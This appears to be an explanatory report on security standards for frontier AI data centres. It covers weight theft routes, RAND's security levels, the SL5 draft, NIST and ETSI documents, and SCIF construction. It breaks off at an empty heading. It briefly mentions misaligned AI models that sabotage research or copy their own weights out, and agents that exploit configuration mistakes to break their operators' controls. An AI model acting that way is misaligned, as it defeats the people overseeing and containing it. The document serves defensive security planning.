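# Security Standards for Frontier AI Data Centres: Hardened Facilities, Confidential Computing and Hardware Key Protection

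## What a frontier AI data centre holds and how it could be stolen

A frontier AI data centre is a building or campus where a company trains or runs the most capable AI models. Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone who copies those files and knows the model's design can run the model on other hardware, without the owner's safeguards or monitoring. Security standards for these facilities aim to protect the files from thieves, including the intelligence services of the most capable states, while many thousands of chips are reading them.

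The standards are recent and most are still drafts, but they use older techniques taken from rooms built for classified intelligence work, chips that can hide a computation from the machine's own administrators, and the tamper-resistant devices where banks keep cryptographic keys.

### Inside the cluster

Accelerators do the bulk of the computation. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google designs its own kind, the TPU. Each accelerator has a stack of very fast memory packaged beside it. Ordinary processors (CPUs), known as hosts, start the jobs and feed the accelerators with data. Cisco (2026) describes a rack built around NVIDIA's GB300 chips with 18 compute trays, each holding two CPUs and four GPUs, for a total of 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs. Frontier developers use clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the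 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. At 72 GPUs per rack, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks.

No single chip can hold or train a frontier model, so the links between chips matter as much as the chips. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* names four networks:

- NVLink joins the GPUs within one rack.
- The cluster interconnect joins the racks, so that GPUs across the hall can work on one job.
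- A front-end network connects the machines to storage and to the rest of the data centre.
- A management network, separate from the others, lets administrators configure and repair everything.

The management network carries little traffic, but it deserves close attention because it leads to each server's baseboard management controller. This small extra computer on the motherboard can restart the server, change its boot settings and replace its firmware, whatever the main operating system is doing. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), an initial public draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in July 2026, places these controllers among the most serious weak points. The draft divides a cluster into four zones: computing, data storage, management, and an access zone through which users, administrators and outside data come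 in. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the power and cooling plant and the staff to separate work.

### Weights, checkpoints and their size

Training adjusts a very large collection of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes them plainly as sequences of numbers stored in a file or a series of files. The largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion of these numbers in June 2025, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer. The file size follows by multiplication. For a model with two trillion weights stored at one byte each:

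2,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 2 terabytes

At two bytes per weight, also a common format, the same model takes 4 terabytes.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the training state that lets a run resume after a failure. In the largest clusters, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. A checkpoint is larger than the weights alone because the widely used Adam training method keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes each, those averages add 16 terabytes to the example above. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 2 terabytes of weights, so every checkpoint the operator keeps is another complete copy of the model to guard.

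IAPS argues that the size of model weights makes them unusually defensible, because nobody can memorise them or read them out over the telephone, and they are hard to send out unnoticed. Size helps on a monitored network, but it does much less to stop someone carrying the weights out by hand, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a shirt pocket. The algorithms and training recipes behind a model have no such protection, because an engineer can memorise them.

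A model's weights are worth stealing because a model costs far more to train than to run. Much of the later work on protecting weights builds on a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024). The report's figures, which are now old, put training costs at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy.

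Meta's LLaMA leaked online in 2023, and in January 2024 a model with 70 billion weights leaked from the French company Mistral, apparently through someone outside the firm. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* (Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, 2024) used the two cases to argue that AI developers should borrow security habits from fields such as nuclear energy. Neither case is evidence about what a determined state could do.

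### Where the weights lie unencrypted

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest on a disk, data in transit across a network, and data in use, which is held in the memory of a machine that is computing with it. Encryption for the first two is routine and strong. Data in use is harder to protect because a processor normally needs unencrypted values to compute. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted values, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it far from usable at the scale and speed that large models require.

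When a training run restarts from a checkpoint, a host requests the file from storage and receives it over the front-end network. The host, or the storage service on its behalf, decrypts the file. The host then passes pieces of the model to the accelerators, which hold them in their own memory, change them at every training step and continually exchange updates with one another. At intervals, the weights return by the same route and are saved to disk as a new checkpoint. In an ordinary cluster, without special hardware protection, an intruder at each point would find the following.

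| Point on the path | State of the data | Can an intruder there read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | At rest | No, without the key |
| Network from storage to host | In transit | No, if the operator encrypts the link |
| Host memory | In use | Yes |
| Connection from host to accelerator | In transit | Yes |
| Accelerator memory | In use | Yes |
| Links between accelerators | In transit | Usually yes, piece by piece |
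| New checkpoint leaving the accelerators | In transit | Yes, until the host or the storage service encrypts it |

Serving a finished model to customers follows only the first half of this path, but the weights stay readable in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs. Serving machines therefore need as much protection as training machines.

### Three tools and the gap each closes

A SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility) is a space that the US government has accredited for handling highly classified intelligence, built to the rules of the directive ICD 705. Its walls, doors and entry rules are meant to stop threats that disk encryption does not, such as a visitor photographing a screen, a recorder in a meeting room or an antenna next door.

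Confidential computing protects data while it is in use, which is the gap in the middle of the table. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read or alter. An intruder who takes over the host finds only encrypted data there. The hardware can also issue a signed statement of what code is running in the TEE, called attestation. The technique began on CPUs, and in May 2024 OpenAI described GPU versions as only just reaching the market.

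A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates, stores and uses cryptographic keys without releasing them in readable form. Keys need this protection because anyone who obtains the key to an encrypted file can open it, however strong the cipher. An HSM cannot hold the model itself, which is far too large and which thousands of chips need at once. OpenAI contrasted model weights with the master keys used to verify websites' identities. Owners can keep those keys permanently offline and under physical guard, but weights must be online to be useful.

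### How a thief could get in

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts and the public record of real attacks to identify 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. It found that the vast majority had been used in the real world. Most follow one of four routes, and a serious operation would probably combine several.

Remote intrusion starts with a stolen password or a software flaw. The attacker then gains further access until they control an account or machine that can read the weights. Operators cannot block all remote access, because customers must be able to send requests to the model and researchers must be able to work on it. Management controllers are especially valuable targets, since malicious firmware on them can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a replaced disk. Some developers now spread one training run over several sites, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that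 attackers may intercept the long-distance links between them.

Insiders already have access, and RAND's experts, who disagreed about much else, broadly agreed that the risk they pose was significant. The best-documented case involves code and took little skill. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, quotes the indictment of a Google employee who pasted source material into a notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. In a less clear case, Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reported that US authorities charged an OpenAI employee in October 2026 with trying to record audio through a device hidden behind a conference-room television. He was charged only under a recording law, not accused of stealing trade secrets or working for a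 foreign government, and his lawyer called the alleged conduct out of character. A microphone in a meeting room would pick up research ideas but not model weights.

Tampered hardware can give an attacker access to a data centre's systems before the site opens. IAPS warns about cables, cooling and power equipment as well as chips, and considers components made in China especially risky. Some malicious hardware is cheap and available to anyone. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of the device it plugs into. High demand increases the risk, because a company rushing to install many thousands of accelerators has little time to inspect them.

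Someone with physical access, such as a burglar, a bribed technician or a soldier, could also remove a drive, attach a device or measure the hardware's electromagnetic emissions and power draw. Those measurements sometimes reveal an encryption key. IAPS thinks current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them, though secret chip designs make this hard for outsiders to study. RAND's experts disagree sharply about how feasible measurement attacks are, which makes it hard to judge whether shielding a whole building is worth the expense. The physical attacks RAND considers also include armed break-ins and military takeover, which seem unlikely in Texas but more plausible in some of the other places where companies are building.

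Attackers can also copy a model through distillation, which needs none of these routes. They send the model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a warning from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI that China-based companies were doing this to American models. Because the attackers use the service as customers, physical security and key protection don't stop them. The defence is to watch how customers use the service.

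### Theft and sabotage

Theft copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice. Sabotage damages the model or stops the work, for example by poisoning the training data, altering weights in memory or attacking the cooling plant. An intruder who can write to accelerator memory can often read it too, so the same access may allow both. But a defence against one can weaken protection against the other. OpenAI suggested researching remote "kill switches" that would isolate a data centre or wipe its data when somebody breaks in. These would be useful against a thief, but a saboteur who gained control of one could use it to destroy months of training. Deleting spare checkpoints similarly leaves fewer copies to steal but also fewer to recover from. RAND's report covers only theft, and so do its Security Levels, five grades of protection defined by the attacker each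 should withstand.

### The proposals of 2024

The public case for such facilities emerged over a few weeks in spring 2024. OpenAI's post of 3 May proposed six measures: trusted computing for accelerators, isolated networks and tenants, stronger physical and operational security, audits specific to AI, the use of AI for cyber defence, and continued research with layered controls. RAND's full report came out the same month. In June, Aschenbrenner called for data centres with no outside network connection and defences like those of the most secure military bases. He also wanted researchers to work in SCIFs, and vetting modelled on government security clearances. He wanted the same protection for the clusters that serve customers, which he expected to be larger than the training clusters and less well guarded.

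The two proposals differ on airgapping, which still divides designers. OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term, because AI services are inherently connected and somebody always has to manage the machines. It preferred flexible isolation for the most sensitive work. Aschenbrenner thought private companies could not hold off a full Chinese effort without government help. He relied on one unnamed security expert's estimate, which is thin evidence, although he could also cite Google DeepMind's admission that its protections were at the lowest level of its own scale.

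OpenAI's practice in 2024 was more modest than either proposal. Its post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published on 5 June 2024, described training clusters on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where several people had to approve access to stored weights and outgoing traffic could reach only listed destinations. These were sound cloud-security measures, but the post did not describe any use of SCIFs or confidential accelerators. In the NIST draft of July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson still found no established standards or best practices specifically for AI data centre security.

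## Choosing a security level and a standard to build to

An operator first has to decide which attackers the facility should withstand. A well-run commercial cloud can be enough to protect a model against criminals. To withstand a major intelligence service working at full effort, the operator needs special buildings, heavily vetted staff and accelerators with security features that chip makers do not yet offer in full. These take years to arrange, so an operator that aims too low cannot quickly correct the mistake.

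### Five classes of attacker

RAND grades attackers by the resources behind a single operation, using five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same definitions.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
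| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure. Insiders have far less money and skill, but they have access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
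| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in two rows. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of targets ever justify an OC5 operation. Running 100 OC4 operations at full budget would cost $1 billion, the maximum budget for one OC5 operation. Whether a company needs to plan for OC4 or OC5 therefore depends on how badly a government wants the company's model.

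Insiders are hard to place on this scale. A disgruntled senior researcher doesn't have a million dollars or nine colleagues, but can already open files that a criminal gang would spend months trying to reach. RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs because defending well against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

### What each Security Level requires

The five Security Levels match the five attacker classes, so an SL3 system should stop OC3 attackers. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" the matching attacker. It describes SL5 more weakly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

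SL1 and SL2 consist of ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication, prompt software updates, encrypted weights and logs of who used them. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. After the Google case, a frontier developer has little reason to stop at SL2.

At SL3, the operator keeps the weights in centrally managed storage on dedicated machines. Staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Guards or locks protect the data centre at all times, and the operator searches it for intruders and hidden devices. RAND also wants the operator to monitor its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. SL3 does not require confidential computing, and the network can have outside connections.

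SL4 is the first level to call for confidential computing, though only "when available". RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production. An SL4 operator also isolates weight storage and fits hardware that limits how fast data can leave it. The operator posts more guards, records every entry, bans personal devices near the equipment and installs shielding against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks. At the most critical points, the operator relies on specialised hardware rather than trusting software or general-purpose hardware.

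Under SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, except when a model is in production use. Everyone who enters works under supervision, and most of the hardware's communication functions are disabled. The operator also adds noise and time delays to hinder anyone measuring the machines, and uses mathematical proof to check key hardware components. Overall protection should match what the US government requires for Top Secret information in a SCIF. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Because these numbers double at each level, they look more like a rule of thumb than the result of a calculation.

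RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that full compliance would probably need help from the national security community. The hardest part was serving a model to customers, because that requires an outside connection and SL5 requires an isolated network. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for sites that only run finished models, using one-way data links and mathematically verified components. According to the paper, operators could build such sites today with proven technology. The sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which suits a national security agency better than a research lab that changes its code every day.

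### How far to trust the levels

The levels are structured expert opinion. RAND's 32 interviewees included 14 senior people at frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in security, and six government specialists. The others came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. To compile the list of 38 attacks, the researchers looked for a real case of each possible attack. They also accepted attacks that most of the experts who commented thought new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

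The experts scored the feasibility of each attack for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. For example, if the experts had scored a way of reading a chip's emissions 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, and 2 for OC4, the defence against it would enter at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks were of this kind, probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states. RAND adjusted the lists after further rounds of consultation, so the published benchmarks do not follow mechanically from the scores.

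The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus whatever specific defence the attack is meant to defeat. They help identify which attacks deserve attention, but a major limitation of the method is that it does not show whether a finished SL4 facility would stop an OC4 operation, because RAND neither built nor attacked such a facility.

A score also describes a single operation, and persistence changes the odds. If an attack has a 10% chance of success, then the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

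1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%

The experts agreed less about how to defend against stronger attackers. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed only over details of SL3. For higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A compromise between these views isn't very useful. The experts also agreed more about which measures belonged in a level than about which mattered most, so a company that can afford only half of the SL4 measures gets little guidance on which to choose.

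RAND thinks its scores may be too low. National security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so any estimate from public cases will miss much of what states can do. The analysis also assumes that a foreign government is acting in secret. A company's weights would be much harder to protect if its own government were willing to use its power against firms on its soil.

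Brass-Gershovich and colleagues fill another gap by adding a separate five-level scale for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models cheaper or better. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, somebody who stole two years' worth of insights could match an older model with an eighth of the computing power:

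24 months ÷ 8 months = 3 halvings, and ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

Their list has 44 attacks, including six new ones specific to insights, such as drawing a researcher out in conversation or reading a laptop over someone's shoulder. A company can set the two levels separately, and they give the example of SL4 for weights with level 2 for insights. Protecting insights at levels 4 and 5 interferes with daily work more than protecting weights does, because the secrets are in people's heads and conversations.

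### Why ordinary standards fit badly

After choosing a level, the operator needs a document detailed enough to build from. RAND's benchmarks are lists of measures, which RAND says are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Most companies would prefer a standard their auditors already know.

The best-known standard in the United States is NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. A control is a single safeguard, such as a rule that two people must approve a change. Operators choose controls according to how much damage a breach would do. Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the Department of Defense's standard for cloud companies that handle information classified as Secret. *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for selecting controls, describes IL6 as a stack of four rulebooks built on SP 800-53, in which later ones override earlier ones when they conflict. ISO/IEC 27001, an international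 standard for managing information security, requires a company to assess its own risks and run a system for treating them, but lets the company decide which attackers matter.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis published in February 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, assessed SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and several other widely used standards against a data centre with one owner and one tenant, used only to train frontier models. It found the standards effective for the environments they were written for, but they rest on assumptions that don't hold for a training cluster.

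One assumption is that network traffic can be inspected. A normal data centre has monitoring at its boundary and inspection points between its internal segments. In a training cluster, accelerators exchange an enormous volume of data inside the building. The links between them have no place for an inspection device, and monitoring products made for offices may not keep up.

Existing standards also give too little guidance on who may access checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to protect checkpoint storage the way they protect their most privileged systems. It recommends similar protection for the management network, because an attacker who compromises one controller can go on to compromise many more across the cluster.

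Incident response also works differently. The usual advice is to disconnect a suspect machine and investigate. In a large training run, a pause can leave the whole cluster idle. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, stopping 100,000 GPUs for a day costs:

100,000 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $4.8 million

A manager facing that bill will be tempted to let the run continue. Existing standards offer little help with the decision because they lack even common terms for incidents such as a poisoned checkpoint or stolen weights.

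According to the analysis, few companies make accelerators and their networking equipment, so customers have little power to demand better security from them. Ordinary data-centre standards rarely require controls on electromagnetic leakage. The comparison is on paper only, without evidence from actual break-ins, and it covers a narrow case that excludes shared clusters and sites that serve customers. It is still sensible to follow its advice to start with the high-impact set of controls in SP 800-53 and write an overlay for the parts that do not fit.

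### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The most ambitious attempt at such an overlay is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), a preliminary draft released as version 0.1 and dated March 2026. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, with about 100 people on its technical track. Contributors include the heads of security at OpenAI and at the cloud company Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. According to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

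The Task Force wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It therefore started with the work that takes longest, such as building facilities, buying hardware and persuading chip makers to change future designs. Thiergart and colleagues argue that nobody can do this work at short notice, and that customers can't influence a chip's design once the chip is finished.

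The draft has three main parts. An overview describes the intended architecture for network, physical, machine, personnel and supply-chain security. A chapter on facilities adapts the rules for SCIFs, because SP 800-53 has no equivalent. The third part changes or adds controls in ten of SP 800-53's control families, so an operator that already follows SP 800-53 can see what SL5 would add.

The draft assumes an OC5 attacker and protects more than RAND's levels do. It covers model weights, research, software, and the data going into and out of models, and it aims to prevent sabotage and disruption as well as theft. It also treats a misaligned AI model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a kind of insider, but it has no measures specific to that threat yet.

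Version 0.1 leaves out a great deal. Most of the controls an SL5 facility would need already exist in other high-security baselines, and the draft leaves a detailed mapping from IL6 to a later version. The isolated network supports training and internal use, so a company would need other arrangements to serve the public. The draft also lists as unresolved whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, and whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a top intelligence service. If the links cannot, training one model across several sites may become impractical under the draft's rules.

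### Three other documents from 2026

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, is much closer to something a company could start on now. It turns the short SL3 benchmark into 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53. These address 31 attacks that the researchers consider highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. Implementing all 262 would still not prepare a company for an attack by a state, and RAND does not claim that it would.

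NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, has more official standing but is less demanding for operators. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay, SP 800-234. The draft identifies the differences, describes the threats they create and suggests basic solutions. Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines on the computing environment, so it does not yet give builders requirements to meet. It does not cover the building, plant, staff, site perimeter or supply chain, so an operator who followed only this draft could secure the cluster but leave the facility unprotected.

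*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, uses more binding language, with "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It is a finished technical specification, TS 104 033 version 1.1.1, dated May 2026. The "shall" rules require a platform to start up only with verified software, close its external debugging ports after manufacture, forbid remote logins with full administrator rights, process models in isolated environments and keep each customer's resources separate.

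ETSI wrote the specification for designers of computing platforms, both in data centres and in smaller installations near users. Much of it concerns customers who share a machine, which matters less to a lab with its own cluster. The specification recommends but does not require protecting the connection between a CPU and an accelerator, and its detailed confidential-computing design is in non-binding annexes. It also builds on ETSI's baseline for internet-connected consumer devices, which is a modest starting point for defending against an intelligence service.

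| Document | Status | Scope | Intended attacker | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues | Preliminary draft 0.1, March 2026 | Facilities, networks, chips, staff and supply chain for training and internal use | OC5 | Most existing high-security controls, public serving, measures against misaligned AI |
| SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson | Initial public draft, July 2026 | Computing, storage, access and management in AI data centres | No single class; organised by threat | Building, staff, supply chain, power and cooling |
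| SL3 controls, by RAND | Published research proposal, August 2026 | 262 controls for protecting weights | OC3: organised crime and insiders | Defence against state operations |
| TS 104 033, by ETSI | Published specification, version 1.1.1, May 2026 | Hardware and software of AI computing platforms | No single class; emphasis on customers sharing a platform | Building construction, staff vetting |
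| SP 800-53 | In force; Revision 5 dates from 2020 | General catalogue of controls | Depends on the controls chosen | Accelerator networks, checkpoints and AI-specific incidents |
| Impact Level 6 | In force | US military cloud services handling Secret information | Threats to classified information | AI training as a distinct use |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | In force; 2022 edition | Management of information security in any organisation | The company decides | Specific protection for weights or accelerators |

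These documents suit different stages of the work, and an operator can combine them. RAND's SL3 controls and the SL5 draft both use the terminology of SP 800-53, so a company can begin with the SL3 controls and move to the SL5 draft without discarding its records or retraining its auditors. The ETSI specification is more useful as a purchasing checklist, since it sets out what a hardware supplier's platform must do. Meeting ISO/IEC 27001 may reassure customers, but on its own it is very little evidence that a state couldn't steal the weights.

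### The American call for standards

In July 2025, the White House issued its AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST responded a year later with Guo and Tomlinson's draft of SP 800-239, a joint effort by its computer security laboratory and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Public comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026.

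The draft is voluntary for private companies, but they may still end up having to follow it. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that SP 800-53 began as guidance for federal agencies, and government contractors now have to implement it. The article expects that SP 800-239 could likewise be written into procurement rules and private contracts once it is final. It also notes that the draft describes security in shared data centres as a joint responsibility of operators, customers and model owners, but puts most of the work on operators.

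On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued the next federal publication in this area, a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST considers them progress on a separate recommendation in the Action Plan, about incident response. The NIST centre involved had by then changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order on terminology.

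The October practices contain no rules for walls, chips or keys, but they are useful to a data-centre operator because they address the threat for which the SL5 draft still lacks specific measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they concern agents that break their operator's controls without being instructed to. Under the practices, developers should expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes, and the copying of model weights is a particular concern.

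Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* had proposed a much larger national programme to develop the hardware, software, staffing and facilities that SL5 needs, so that the government and industry would have the option of SL5 protection if it became strategically important. Such a programme would address the main weakness in the Action Plan's approach, which is that requiring a secure accelerator in a standard does not ensure that anyone develops one.

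### An example: a lab close to automating AI research

Suppose a lab's models already run many of its experiments and may soon do most of its research. The lab has one large training site, plans another and earns money from public access to its older models.

The choice for a leading AI lab is between SL4 and SL5. SL2 is too low, because hundreds of employees could misuse their access. SL3 deals with those employees and with criminals, but not with OC4 operations. Capable countries run many of these each year, and a leading lab is an obvious target.

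The case for SL5 is strong for this lab. Thiergart and colleagues call an AI lab approaching fully automated research a primary use case for their standard. A model that can do AI research could help build its own successor, so a government that stole it would gain a way to make further progress as well as a finished product. If a government could not steal the model, it might want to sabotage it. Both motives make the lab a plausible target for one of the few OC5 operations that a state will fund. The risk of sabotage is also a reason to use the SL5 draft instead of RAND's original benchmark, which covers only theft.

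Isolation is also less of a burden for such a lab than for most AI companies. A model that is valuable mainly for internal research can run on a network with no outside connection. The lab can serve its older models from separate, less protected sites, as long as the new model's weights never go there. If the lab wanted to sell access to the new model immediately, SL5 would be a much harder choice.

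Some of RAND's own experts doubted whether anything could hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, the extra money spent on SL5 will not keep out the strongest attackers, but much of it would still help against OC4 operations, which are far more numerous. Long construction times also favour an early start. A lab that begins SL5 work and later decides that SL4 is enough will have wasted some money, but a lab that builds to SL4 and then needs SL5 could be years from having a suitable building.

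If the lab begins RAND's SL3 controls in January 2027, it should finish between July 2027 and January 2028. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, but its draft cites an OpenAI forecast of automated researchers by 2028, so the model may well be ready before the facility. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before paying for the next, but says those with only a few years should start the slowest higher-level measures in parallel. This lab should therefore treat SL3 as urgent work for its existing site, design the planned site for SL5 and begin talking to chip suppliers now. If the model is ready first, managers will have to choose between delaying its use and running it with protection they already consider inadequate.

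The lab also has to set a security level for its research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would allow a much lower level for these than for the weights, but that would be a poor choice here because a state with its own large clusters could use stolen training methods to build a similar model without the weights. The SL5 draft includes research and software among the assets it protects, so a lab that adopts it also has to bring its researchers' work inside the protected network.

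## Building the facility to the standard of a classified-information room

A lab planning a new site for SL5 has to settle its walls, pipe openings and cable routes early. The SL5 draft takes most of its rules for these from the US government's rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). *ICD 705*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in May 2010, sets the policy, and ODNI's *ICS 705-1*, from September 2010, gives the physical and technical standards. Builders mostly work from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, version 1.5 (March 2020). According to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, a guide for contractors from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, version 1.5.1 is now in force and a revised version is coming.

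These documents don't bind an AI company that holds no classified intelligence, but they are useful to such a company because they are public, detailed and familiar to many builders. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, puts the number of secure areas in American private companies at over ten thousand, although the most common kind is a simpler Defense Department room with fewer protections than a SCIF.

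### The site and its outer layers

Before the company awards a building contract, the site security manager must write a construction security plan and the government's accrediting official must approve it. The plan sets out who may work on the site, how guards check and search them, and who may see the drawings. The specifications recommend using American companies that employ American citizens for both design and construction. These controls start early because a worker could defeat a wall's protection by hiding a transmitter inside it during construction.

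The specifications use the term "security in depth" for outer layers of protection that make guards more likely to notice an intruder before the intruder reaches the SCIF. One layer is enough, and it can be a fence with controlled gates, a building with its own entry checks, alarmed offices around the room, or a compound with a dedicated response force. SCIFs outside the United States must have at least one layer. Inside the country the layers are optional, but an operator that has them may be able to build lighter walls and allow guards more time to respond to an alarm.

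### Walls, floor, ceiling and openings

A SCIF's floor and ceiling must meet the same standard as its walls. The walls run from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, so that nobody can climb over them above the ceiling tiles. A standard wall has metal or wooden studs, sound-absorbing fill and three layers of ⅝-inch plasterboard, two of them on the inside, with sealant along the top and bottom.

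How strong the walls must be depends on how the occupants store classified material. In closed storage, everything is locked in approved safes when the room is empty, while in open storage it can stay out. An operator can't put a rack of accelerators in a safe at night, so a data hall has to count as open storage or, if staff are always present, as a continuous operation. For open storage without outer layers of security, the specifications suggest adding steel mesh or half-inch plywood to the wall. In their chapter on sites abroad, these reinforced walls count as five minutes of protection against forced entry. A full vault needs at least eight inches of reinforced concrete or a welded steel lining.

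Every opening weakens the perimeter, so the specifications call for as few as possible. Electricity should enter at one point. Pipes and cables that serve other rooms should not cross the SCIF unless the accrediting official agrees. A duct with an opening larger than 96 square inches, roughly 25 centimetres on each side, generally needs steel bars or a grille, with a hatch for inspecting them. Metal pipes can carry electrical signals out of the room, so a government TEMPEST specialist may ask for grounding or a non-conducting section. The SL5 draft bans windows except where safety codes require them, and any required windows must not open.

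The draft also calls for walls that meet Sound Group 3 or 4. At Group 3, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. At Group 4, even very loud sounds are barely audible outside.

### Doors, sensors and the five-minute response

A SCIF has one main entrance, with a high-security combination lock and an access control device. Emergency exits have alarms that stay on day and night. The specifications recommend an entry vestibule where practical. Thiergart and colleagues require one at every entry and exit of the protected area, with two interlocking doors, more than one proof of identity, and sensors that detect a second person following the first. The personnel rules cover who may pass through those doors without an escort.

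Intrusion detection combines switches on the perimeter doors with motion sensors inside. The system must be separate from the fire alarm. If it fails, cleared staff must occupy the room until it works again, or guards must watch the outside. The specifications allow no more than one false alarm per alarm zone in 30 days. Motion sensors suit offices that are empty at night, so they add little in a data hall where technicians work all night. Security there depends more on the doors and on staff noticing strangers.

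When an alarm sounds, guards must respond within 15 minutes for closed storage and five minutes for open storage. The government's specifications extend five minutes to 15 where the site has outer layers. The SL5 draft repeats the basic figures without mentioning the extension, and the shorter limit is the safer one for a data hall. Suppose an intruder reaches a server holding the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example and can copy it to a drive at 7 gigabytes per second:

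2,000 gigabytes ÷ 7 gigabytes per second ≈ 286 seconds

That is just under five minutes, and pulling out a disk that already holds a copy would take seconds. The wall's five minutes of resistance help only if the alarm sounds before the intruder starts cutting. A sensor inside the room or on its doors may not trigger until the intruder has broken through. For a data hall, sensors at the fence and in the corridors would therefore probably help more than a thicker wall.

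### Red Zones, Black Zones and the cables between them

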